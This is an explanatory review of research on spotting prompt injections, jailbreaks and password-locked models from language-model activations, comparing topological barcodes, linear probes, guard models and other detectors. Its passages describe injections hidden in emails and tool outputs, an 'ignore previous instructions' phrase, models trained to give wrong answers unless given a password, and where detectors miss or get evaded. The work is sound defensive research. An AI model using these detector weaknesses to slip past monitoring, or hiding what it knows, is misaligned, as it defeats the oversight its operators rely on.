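The prompt injections came from a dataset that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built for a detector called TaskTracker (*Get my drift?*, 2024). Each input combines a user's request with a passage of text for the model to consult. In half of the 62,268 test inputs, the passage also contains an instruction that the user did not write. The six models were two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3, two of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Mixtral.

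At each of five layers, Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 activations from the clean inputs and another 64 from the injected ones. They computed a barcode for every sample and summarised it with 41 statistics, such as the average distance at which clusters merge, the number of loops and how long the loops last. They then dropped statistics that largely duplicated others and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, on 70% of the samples. It labelled all the remaining samples correctly, in all six models and at every layer tested.

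For the other attack, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly, unless the prompt contained a password. The training data had 3,347 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question appeared once with the password and the correct answer, and once with no password and a wrong answer. The researchers then compared the models' activations without the password (the "locked" state) and with it. For Mistral 7B, the classifier again separated the samples perfectly.

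### How consistent the pattern is

With prompt injections, clusters merged later in all six models. There were usually fewer loops, and they appeared later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", although the points are further apart. In the largest model, though, injections reduced the number of loops only at some layers. In the smallest, injected samples had about 136 more loops than clean ones at the last layer.

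The two attacks did not always change the clouds in the same direction. The table shows average differences for Mistral 7B. A positive number fits the reported pattern, if the locked state counts as the attacked one.

| Layer | Injection: how much later loops appear | Injection: how many fewer loops | Locked: how much later loops appear | Locked: how many fewer loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 3.8 | 0.005 | 27.2 |
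| 8 | 0.03 | 118.9 | 0.19 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 154.8 | −0.04 | 10.9 |
| 24 | 0.57 | 154.0 | −0.67 | −0.2 |
| 32 | 14.74 | 166.4 | −14.65 | 9.3 |

At the last layer, injections make the loops appear later, and locking the model makes them appear earlier by almost the same amount. Treating the unlocked state as the attack would make the two shifts agree at this layer but disagree at layer 8. The number of loops is more consistent, since the locked state had fewer in nine of the ten combinations of model and layer. The results therefore support a shared tendency towards fewer loops better than a shared change in when they appear. Perfect classification doesn't require either pattern, because Fay and colleagues trained a separate classifier each time, and each could learn whichever direction of change separated its own data.

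Activations also vary with how the model responds to an attack. Fay and colleagues measured how evenly each activation's 30 nearest neighbours were spread in different directions. In the middle layers of the smaller Llama 3, the neighbours were spread more evenly for injections the model obeyed or ignored than for clean inputs, and less evenly for injections it refused.

### Groups of thousands and single prompts

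A barcode can't separate one prompt from another in this way, because a single prompt is only one point, with no clusters to merge and no loops. Even a very weak difference between individual inputs can be enough to separate groups perfectly. In the earlier example of two bell curves a tenth of a standard deviation apart, a threshold halfway between the averages would be little better than chance for single inputs, but it would be right about 99.9% of the time for the averages of groups of 4,096.

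Barcode statistics are more complicated than averages, but like averages, they become steadier in larger samples. When Fay and colleagues increased the sample size, barcodes from the same condition became more alike and those from different conditions moved further apart.

The samples also overlapped. There were about 31,000 activations of each kind, so each one appeared in about eight of the 64 samples, and nearly all the activations in a test sample had also appeared in training samples. This overlap probably didn't cause the perfect scores, because at the middle and last layers of Mistral 7B, the classifier still made no mistakes with 30 samples of only 100 activations each, which would hardly have overlapped.

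Individual activations in this dataset were easy to classify without topology. Fay and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected activations. The classifiers' accuracy was 87.0%, 88.8% and 99.5% at the first layer, and all three scored 100% from the sixteenth layer onwards. Fay and colleagues write that the barcodes generally outperform these methods, particularly in early layers, but each barcode classification uses 4,096 activations, while the linear classifiers use one at a time. The researchers also say their main aim was to explain how attacked activations differ, which doesn't require perfect accuracy on single inputs.

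The TaskTracker detector itself works on single inputs. It records the model's activation after the user's request and again after the passage, subtracts the first from the second, and labels the difference with a linear classifier. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained one classifier for each model on more than 400,000 pairs of clean and injected inputs, none containing jailbreaks or malicious instructions. On the test set, which contained both, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.99 for every model. On a private dataset with longer documents, more languages and subtler injections, the classifier for the larger Phi-3 scored 0.934 before retraining and 0.989 after. These results are much more direct evidence for a usable detector than the barcodes, although linear classifiers of this kind can do considerably worse on datasets they were not trained on.

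### Other differences between the clouds

Abdelnabi and colleagues took the clean test passages from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset whose examples usually contain several paragraphs. They put most of the test injections into passages from SQuAD, a similar dataset with single paragraphs. Fay and colleagues trained all their classifiers on this test set, so the classifiers could have learned to recognise the source of a passage rather than the injection. TaskTracker's own classifiers could not have learned this, because both the clean and the injected examples in their training data came from SQuAD.

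The results at Mistral 7B's first layer suggest that the shortcut may matter. The TaskTracker classifier had an AUROC of only 0.70 there, while the best of the three classifiers trained on the test set itself was 99.5% accurate. The comparison isn't exact, since TaskTracker used differences between activations and was trained on other kinds of injection. But a first layer has done very little processing, so it would be surprising if its activations were already enough to detect an attack so reliably.

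The way Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded the activations may also have contributed to the pattern. Before taking them from the last token, they asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. An injected input contains one more request than its clean counterpart, and these extra requests come from thousands of coding tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks. The activations might spread out simply because the lists of requests are more varied, and the same might happen if the user had made the extra requests. Testing clean inputs with equally varied, legitimate requests would help to settle this.

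These problems don't affect the password experiment, which used the same kind of question in both states. But it also lacks a harmless comparison, such as a model trained to answer in French when it sees a password. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the change in shape comes from hiding knowledge or from having two modes of any kind.

### One barcode for each input

Fay and colleagues also devised an analysis that does produce a barcode for a single input. It plots each of the model's neurons as a point, with its activation at one layer on the horizontal axis and its activation at the next layer on the vertical axis. A neuron whose activation doesn't change lies on the diagonal, and the more its activation changes, the farther it lies from the diagonal. One input to Mistral 7B gives 4,096 points, and the researchers can measure the loops they form as before.

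They did this for 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected inputs on each of three models, but reported only averages, not accuracy on single inputs. The averages differed. For Mistral 7B, the difference disappeared when they shuffled the neurons, so it depended on how particular neurons changed between layers. The direction of the difference varied by layer and model. In Mistral 7B, clean inputs had more loop structure (the combined length of all loop bars) in early layers, and injected inputs had more after about layer 12. The smaller Llama 3 switched at about layer 15 or later, and the smaller Phi-3 did not switch at any layer.

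Fay and colleagues suggest finding the most informative layers without labelled attacks, by looking for those where the statistics vary most across all inputs. In their data, the layers with the most variation tended to separate clean and injected inputs best. But half of those inputs were attacks, which makes such layers much easier to find. If a share π of inputs are attacks and the averages for clean and attack inputs differ by d, the difference adds π(1 − π)d² to the overall variance. This is 0.25d² when half the inputs are attacks but only about 0.001d² when one in a thousand is, so ordinary differences between prompts would probably hide it.

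*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used one barcode per prompt to examine how six small models, including BERT and RoBERTa, distribute attention between tokens. Tsai and colleagues also report topological compression, but they found shorter-lived loops, while Fay and colleagues found longer-lived ones. They had only 20 to 50 samples per condition and did not build a detector. Some of their attack prompts also included an instruction to ignore previous instructions. BERT isn't trained to follow instructions, so the changes they measured in BERT on those prompts must come from the added words and not from a successful attack.

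In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) found a different signal in BERT classifiers. They measured how unevenly a layer responds to small changes in different directions. Three families of attack increased this unevenness, but only after fine-tuning and only in the last layer, whereas Fay and colleagues' pattern begins in early layers. Neither group tested its measure on the other's attacks.

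### From a shared pattern to a detector

Fay and colleagues don't report training a barcode classifier on one model or attack and testing it unchanged on another, which they would need to do to show that one classifier works everywhere. Such a test is possible because the same 41 statistics describe a cloud with any number of dimensions, so the classifier could accept data from a larger model. But many of the statistics are distances, which depend on the size of the activations. In Mistral 7B, injections delayed the loops by 0.03 at the eighth layer and by 14.7 at the last, so a threshold from one layer wouldn't work at the other. Statistics that don't depend on scale, such as the number of loops, would be more likely to transfer.

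Even if the pattern held for every attack, each attack could still occupy a different part of the activation space. *TERM* (2026) found that families of jailbreaks were scattered across several regions of one Llama model's activations and overlapped with harmless prompts. This is compatible with Fay and colleagues' results, since scattered points form a spread-out cloud. But a detector given one prompt can use only that prompt's position, and no single region contained all the jailbreaks.

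A signal in groups could still be useful for monitoring. *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* describes using such signals to detect attacked images in a batch. A company could similarly check batches of prompts for an unusual shape, which might reveal someone sending many attacks. But each of Fay and colleagues' samples was either entirely clean or entirely attacked. At the earlier chatbot's rate of 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts, a batch of 4,096 would contain about four attacks, and the company would still need another detector to find them.

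Attackers might also learn to hide the pattern. Fay and colleagues tested injections from a public contest run by Microsoft, including some designed to evade TaskTracker. The attacked cloud had four loops and the clean one had twelve. But the attacked cloud started with fewer clusters, 50 compared with 64, and a cloud with fewer points usually has fewer loops. The average merging distance, the most informative statistic in the main experiment, was lower for the attacks instead of higher, although the median was slightly higher. The contestants were trying to get past other defences, so they had no reason to change the shape of the cloud.

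## Malicious-prompt probes tested on unseen datasets

An activation probe, such as TaskTracker's, is a classifier that reads a language model's activations. Probes take little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations when it reads the prompt. In the usual tests they score almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.99, but they score lower, sometimes much lower, on prompts from datasets they were not trained on.

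### Building and testing a probe

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this fall for probes intended to flag every kind of malicious prompt. Fomin, who works at the AI-agent security company Zenity, ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded a single vector, the final layer's activation at the token that marks the end of the user's message. A token's activation can draw on all the tokens before it, so these 4,096 numbers can hold information about the whole prompt. Logistic regression then turns the vector h into a probability:

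P(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels of the training prompts but does not change the language model. By default, the probe flags a prompt when the probability is above 0.5.

The dataset collection held about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. These included harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails or software tool output, and attempts to extract a secret password. Most of the benign prompts were business emails from the energy company Enron or everyday questions and instructions. For the main tests, Fomin merged two password datasets, which left 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones.

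The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been tested on. Prompts from every dataset then appear in both the training and test data, so a probe can score well by recognising where a prompt came from. In Fomin's data, for example, a prompt in the style of the Enron emails is always benign. Judging by the sizes and class shares of the datasets, a classifier that identified every prompt's source and always gave that source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time.

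A leave-one-dataset-out test removes this advantage. Fomin trained a probe on 16 of the datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. The table gives the AUROC for each language model under both tests.

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
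| Llama-3.3-70B | not run | 0.910 |

Datasets with only one label make the shortcut easy, but they don't account for the whole drop in accuracy. On five datasets with a real mix of benign and malicious prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training.

Fomin computes each AUROC by pooling the scores from all 17 probes. Some probes may give higher scores overall than others, so part of the fall may reflect mismatched scales rather than poor ranking of prompts. Mismatched scales can't explain all of it, because some individual probes also ranked prompts badly. On BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, a single probe scored every prompt and had an AUROC of only 0.655.

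False alarms rose too. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of new ones, while a probe trained without Enron flagged 17.4%. Many of the other emails in the data came from BIPIA and a similar dataset, LLMail, where emails nearly always carry an injection. The probe trained without Enron therefore probably treated the email format as a sign of an attack.

### Which attacks the probes missed

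Results on individual datasets vary widely around the average. The table gives percentage accuracy on selected datasets, each left out of training, using activations from the final layer. For attack datasets, accuracy is the share of attacks caught, except that BIPIA's figure also covers the 5% of its prompts that are benign. For the two benign datasets, it is the share of prompts that the probe did not flag.

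| Dataset left out | Contents | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 90.8 | 98.5 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8 | 51.7 |
| Yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8 | 77.5 |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 79.4 | 94.6 |
| BIPIA | instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 63.1 | 42.1 |
| LLMail | instructions hidden in emails | 71.4 | 61.5 |
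| InjecAgent | instructions hidden in tool outputs | 98.9 | 64.8 |
| Enron | business emails | 82.6 | 86.5 |
| Dolly | questions and instructions | 99.6 | 99.8 |

AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful things, yet the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model caught 90.8% of the AdvBench prompts and 42.8% of the HarmBench prompts. Testing it only on AdvBench would have greatly overstated its performance. Reading the activations a few tokens later, just before the model begins its reply, raised the HarmBench figure to 65.0% but lowered the LLMail figure from 71.4% to 29.1%. None of the seven combinations of layer and token that Fomin tried was best on every dataset.

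The results on InjecAgent were even more extreme. The probe caught 98.9% of its attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it caught 64.8% using the final layer and 28.7% using layer 50. In each InjecAgent prompt, the model calls a tool and reads the result, a format that none of the benign datasets has. If this format dominates the activations, nearly all of the prompts may fall on the same side of the probe's boundary, and which side may be partly luck. The 98.9% is also weak evidence that the probe detects attacks, since a probe that flagged every tool call would score 100%. Fomin's test includes no harmless tool calls, so it would not reveal such a probe's false alarms.

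Size made little difference to AUROC within the Llama family. It was 0.912 with 8 billion parameters and 0.910 with 70 billion, although the larger model's probe caught far more password attacks and far fewer injections in tool outputs. The comparison is incomplete because Fomin did not run cross-validation on the larger model and used only 299 LLMail prompts with it instead of about 10,000. The two small Qwen models did worst, but they also belong to a different family, so their size may not be the reason. Each probe was trained on its own model's activations, so these results apply to a method refitted for each model rather than to a single probe used on all of them.

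Leaving out one dataset can still leave very similar prompts in the training data, so Fomin also left out whole kinds of attack. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out of training, the share of harmful requests caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, it fell by only about one percentage point. These small drops may overstate how well the probes transfer to new kinds of attack, because the groups Fomin left out do not include the datasets that mix attacks with benign prompts. Several of those datasets contain jailbreaks and attempts to override instructions, so the probes may still have trained on the kinds of attack supposedly left out.

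### Probes against guard models

A probe that loses accuracy on new data could still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with three of them: Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small text classifier for jailbreaks and injections; Meta's Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to recognise harmful content; and Llama-3.1-8B itself, instructed to judge whether each prompt was safe. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught, with the probe's threshold set to match each alternative's false-positive rate on the benign datasets.

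| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Tool-output injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | not tested | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | not tested | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 87.9 | 54.1 |
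| Llama as judge | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 94.5 | 63.4 |

No detector did best on every type of malicious prompt. Llama Guard caught nearly all the harmful requests but little else. The probe performed more evenly across types, but only at the higher false-positive rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%, although Fomin writes that probes beat all three rivals on these injections when false-positive rates match. Neither guard model accepts tool descriptions as input, so Fomin could not test them on InjecAgent.

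Two commercial text classifiers built specifically for prompt injection failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections and no plain harmful requests. Deepset's caught almost every attack but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. Counting the harmful requests against ProtectAI's classifier would be unfair, because a request for dangerous information isn't a prompt injection, but the result does show that the term "malicious prompt" is too vague to use without a definition.

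The judge's results depended on its instructions. In a smaller test of four versions of the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. It caught 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but it also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To see whether the probes relied on shortcuts, Fomin needed inputs that a person could interpret. A single number in an activation usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given token, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, and about 47 are active at a time. One seems to respond to toxic role-play and another to chemicals and explosives.

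Fomin trained a probe on these features and noted the weight wⱼ of each feature j. Training again without dataset i gives a new weight, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio between the two, over all the datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

A feature whose weight barely changes has a retention near 1. If a feature's weight is 2.0 in the full probe and 0.3 without Mosscap, its retention is at most 0.15. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating attacks to indicating benign prompts, or the reverse.

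Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Some of the shortcuts would be hard to spot without retraining. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed a single dataset.

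However, a feature with low retention is not necessarily an accident of data collection. Mosscap and the small dataset merged with it are the only ones devoted to extracting passwords. Even a feature that recognised such attempts perfectly would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because it would do little to help the probe classify the remaining prompts. Mosscap accounts for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts. Some of these may be quirks of Mosscap's format, such as the system prompt that all its examples share, while others may be real signs of one kind of attack.

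A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the final layer's activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 sources. The probes could therefore have used the shortcut, but this isn't evidence that they did, because collections of emails, password attempts and general questions would be easy to tell apart either way.

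### Repairs that did not work

If dataset shortcuts cause the fall in accuracy, removing them should make the fall smaller. When Fomin deleted the 14 unstable features from the Llama probe's input, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features seem to have replaced them. Fomin concludes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap". For Gemma, deleting the 22 unstable features raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, the best result of seven attempted repairs.

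In the most informative attempted repair, Fomin took the classifier that identifies a prompt's source, found the 16 directions in activation space that it relied on most, and projected them out of every activation. This should have made it much harder for a probe trained on the remaining activations to recognise the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent and by 1.75 overall. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing.

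The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. About 9.2% of the malicious-prompt probe's weight vector lay within the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. This is understandable when each kind of attack comes mostly from its own dataset, because "resembles InjecAgent" and "contains an instruction hidden in a tool's output" are then nearly the same property and are hard to separate by any calculation on the same data.

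The remaining repairs changed the probe's training. Fomin penalised the probe for keeping information about a prompt's source, which raised the overall score by 0.4 points but gave unstable results between runs. Giving more weight to small datasets, or to rarer kinds of attack, lowered the score by 0.5 to 1 point. Balancing the labels had almost no effect. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so a better-tuned version of one of these methods might still help.

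### Trigger words and the phrasing of instructions

Fomin's analysis doesn't establish what the probes respond to. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) suspected that they respond to words such as "bomb" and to the phrasing typical of instructions in datasets of harmful requests. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one benign one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from those datasets, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. For example, a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on harmful requests from BeaverTails and benign instructions from Alpaca fell from 99.5% accuracy to 41.7% on AdvBench.

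These losses are far larger than Fomin's, and a likely reason is that Fomin's training data was more varied. Fomin's probe for the same model was trained on 16 datasets instead of two, and it caught 90.8% of AdvBench, which was not among them. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers, but it suggests that an experiment with one training dataset of each kind overstates how badly a well-trained probe would do.

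Wang and colleagues first tested whether detecting these prompts requires a language model. Naive Bayes, an old method that here only counts short word sequences, did about as well as the probes. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

Next, Wang and colleagues changed the meaning of malicious prompts while keeping the phrasing. A language model replaced dangerous terms with harmless ones of a similar form, such as "book" for "bomb", and kept each sentence's structure. The probes judged only 8% to 37% of the resulting harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest. Accuracy recovered when they had the harmless prompts rewritten in different sentence patterns. On Gemma-3-4B it rose to between 83% and 90%, depending on the type of classifier. Both versions were equally harmless, so the probes must have been reacting to how the prompts were written.

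The prompts may differ in how natural they sound as well as in phrasing, though. Swapping words one for one can produce odd requests, as when "launder money" became "lauder clothes", while a fresh paraphrase probably reads more naturally. The odd wording might have caused some of the false alarms.

To test the effect of trigger words, Wang and colleagues ran the probes on the safe half of XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. *The Illusion of Intent* reports an even stronger dependence on vocabulary. Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered its probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is far below chance, so the edited prompts must have contained some cue that misled the probes.

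The language models did much better than the probes that read their activations. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models recognised at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmful and judged at least 99.8% of ordinary instructions harmless. The models can therefore recognise harm in these datasets, but a probe trained on a few examples finds an easier way to separate those examples. Asking the model doesn't work for every kind of attack, though. Fomin used one of the same models as a judge, and it caught 85.8% of harmful requests but only 7.1% of indirect injections.

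### A new model may matter less than a new dataset

If vocabulary is the problem, a probe should do better when the same alarming words appear in both its malicious and its benign training prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose unsafe prompts (such as "How can I kill a person?") use the same words as its safe ones. On types of question left out of training, the probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931 for four models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so the probes used information beyond the words.

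Tsatsos then ran each probe, unchanged, on two models that developers had made by further training the original: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's written reasoning. The AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the further training had rotated the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees.

The geometry helps explain why such a large rotation did so little harm. A probe measures only how far an activation lies along its weight vector. If two groups of prompts formed round clouds of equal size, a 30-degree rotation would preserve cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance the probe measures between them. For the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, more than the angles predict. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. These models all shared the architecture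 of the model they came from, so the result does not show that a probe would work on an unrelated model.

In these experiments, the unchanged probes worked better on a new model of the same family than on a new dataset. On OR-Bench, which contains both toxic requests and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, the original probes' AUROC dropped to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's dropped to 0.640. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests.

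### Training on better counterexamples

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, applied the same idea to injections using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in four simulated applications, including a bank and a travel service. In the usual training data for injection probes, the malicious examples are moments when an agent has just read an injection, and the benign examples are other moments in the same conversations. The two therefore also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven measures of position in the conversation and text length, without the activations or the wording, and it had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98.

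They then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" shows the same moment of the same task as an attack example, but without the injection. A "look-alike" has a block of text formatted like the attack, but containing a harmless notice. The table gives the median result across six language models at the default threshold. For the tests on new applications, they trained the probes on two applications and tested them on the other two.

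| | Usual training data | With the added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged, familiar applications | 80% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged, familiar applications | 98% | 11% |
| Clean twins flagged, new applications | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged, new applications | 94% | 10% |
| Unformatted attacks caught, new applications | 95% | 58% |

The drop in false alarms is large and carried over to applications the probe had never seen. Fomin's repairs were meant to separate attacks from their sources, but they used data in which the two nearly always went together. Kale and Vishwanath changed the data so that this was no longer true. The improvement didn't depend on activations, since a text classifier trained on the same examples flagged 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications instead of 81%.

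As the last row shows, the improved probe missed far more plain-text attacks (those without a formatted block) in new applications. It still ranked them above their clean twins better than the usual probe did, so a lower threshold would recover some of them. Kale and Vishwanath's training look-alikes also copied only one of AgentDojo's attack templates. When they put harmless notices into two other templates, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. It had learned that the copied format can be harmless but had only partly generalized this to other formats. All the tests used AgentDojo, so they don't show how the probes would do on injections from other sources.

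### Asking the model to classify before the probe reads

The language models in Wang and colleagues' experiment could recognise harmful requests when asked to, so a probe might work better if it read the activations after such a question. David and Fomin (2026) tested this in *Prompted to Discriminate* by adding an instruction of about 29 tokens to the end of each prompt, which tells the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the last added token. The system then discards the instruction, so the user gets the same reply as they would have without it.

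For comparison, David and Fomin tried other additions, including an unrelated fact about the ocean, a request to read the message carefully, and an instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with neither label defined. They trained and tested probes for three models on 13 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. Nine of the datasets contained attacks. To calculate AUROC for each of these, they ranked its attacks against a shared pool of benign prompts. The table shows the average change, in hundredths of AUROC, compared with adding nothing.

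| Addition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for a malicious or benign label helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gains tended to be largest where the probe had been weakest. On HarmBench, for example, the AUROC with Llama rose from 0.809 to 0.911. Surprisingly, meaningless labels did almost as well, so the benefit can't come from mentioning malice. David and Fomin attribute it to the classification format.

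Some of the gain comes from simply asking the model to read carefully. With Llama, this neutral request raised the AUROC on HarmBench to 0.884, about three quarters of the improvement. It also lowered the AUROC on Mosscap from 0.828 to 0.634, which is why its average effect appears negligible. A classification instruction did better than the neutral request in 38 of 52 comparisons, usually by a modest amount.

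David and Fomin suggest that the addition aligns scattered directions. If each source of attacks moves the activations away from those of benign prompts in its own direction, a probe trained on some sources would measure the wrong direction for a new one. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, though their probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether a prompt was malicious. When they left one jailbreak method out of training, average accuracy on it was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. They concluded that different methods exploit different features.

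David and Fomin measured the scatter by subtracting the average activation of benign prompts from the average for each source of attacks. On Gemma, the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.18, or about 80 degrees apart. Adding a classification instruction raised the cosine to 0.90, or about 26 degrees. They also computed a direction from all but one source and used it to detect attacks from the source left out. The instruction raised the AUROC on this test from 0.74 to about 0.93.

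This account fits only part of the evidence. On Gemma, any added text raised the transfer AUROC to about 0.93, even the fact about the ocean, so the account doesn't explain why a request to classify works better than other text. Llama's directions already transferred well without added text, with an AUROC of 0.93, yet Llama had the largest average gain in the table. David and Fomin leave open why a classification format should help.

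The meaningless labels also no longer match the real class names when false alarms have to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, asking Llama for an A or B label reduced the average share of attacks caught by 8.4 percentage points, whereas naming the real classes raised it by 19.6. Even with the real names, the probe caught only about half of the attacks in datasets it had not been trained on, and the probes on Gemma and Qwen caught fewer. Qwen gained little on any measure, perhaps because its probe was already good.

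Probes that combine all the tokens of a prompt, including designs that Google developed for monitoring Gemini, also improved, though in most cases by less than probes that read a single token. But all 13 datasets consist of chat-style prompts. David and Fomin did not test tool calls or long conversations, where Fomin's earlier probes had ranged from catching nearly every attack to catching none.

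## Five detectors against twelve families of jailbreak

A probe is only one way of reading a model's internals, so the gaps Fomin found might be specific to probes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested a probe and four detectors of other designs on the same twelve families of published jailbreaks. All five had large gaps, often on different families.

The victim models were Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks included translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording, requests split into harmless-looking parts, prompts that a second language model keeps refining, and strings of characters found by automatic search. Most families had 500 prompts. Three of the twelve were versions of one persuasion method, PAP, and had only 100 prompts in total, yet they made up a quarter of every average. None of the attacks was designed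 to evade the detectors, and every attack prompt counted whether or not it would have produced anything harmful.

### What the detectors measure

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced the most elaborate of the five detectors, MTK. (They are a different group from JailGuard's designers.) MTK keeps a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts these by how close their activations are to the new prompt's and averages the positions of the ten nearest benign ones. With k = 10, the average position is

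r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σⱼ mⱼ

where mⱼ is the number of malicious references closer than the j-th nearest benign one. If the ten closest references are all benign, r is 5.5. If 20 malicious references are closer than any benign one, r is 25.5.

Zhang and colleagues expect r to stay low at every layer for an ordinary prompt. A jailbreak starts from a harmful request, so it should be near the malicious references at some layers and near the benign ones at others. MTK learns the usual sequences from benign prompts and flags unusual ones, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It does this with an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores a data point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, MTK's AUROC averaged 0.940 over ten attacks and four models, and they concluded that it generalises well.

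*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with a compliant reply, computes the gradients of the model's loss with respect to certain weights, and checks them for a pattern that is similar across different jailbreaks. *HiddenDetect* (2025) measures how much the last token's activation points in a direction associated with refusing. The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on MTK's reference prompts, which include harmful requests but no jailbreaks. The fifth detector, a perplexity filter, uses only the text and measures how improbable each stretch of it is under a language model.

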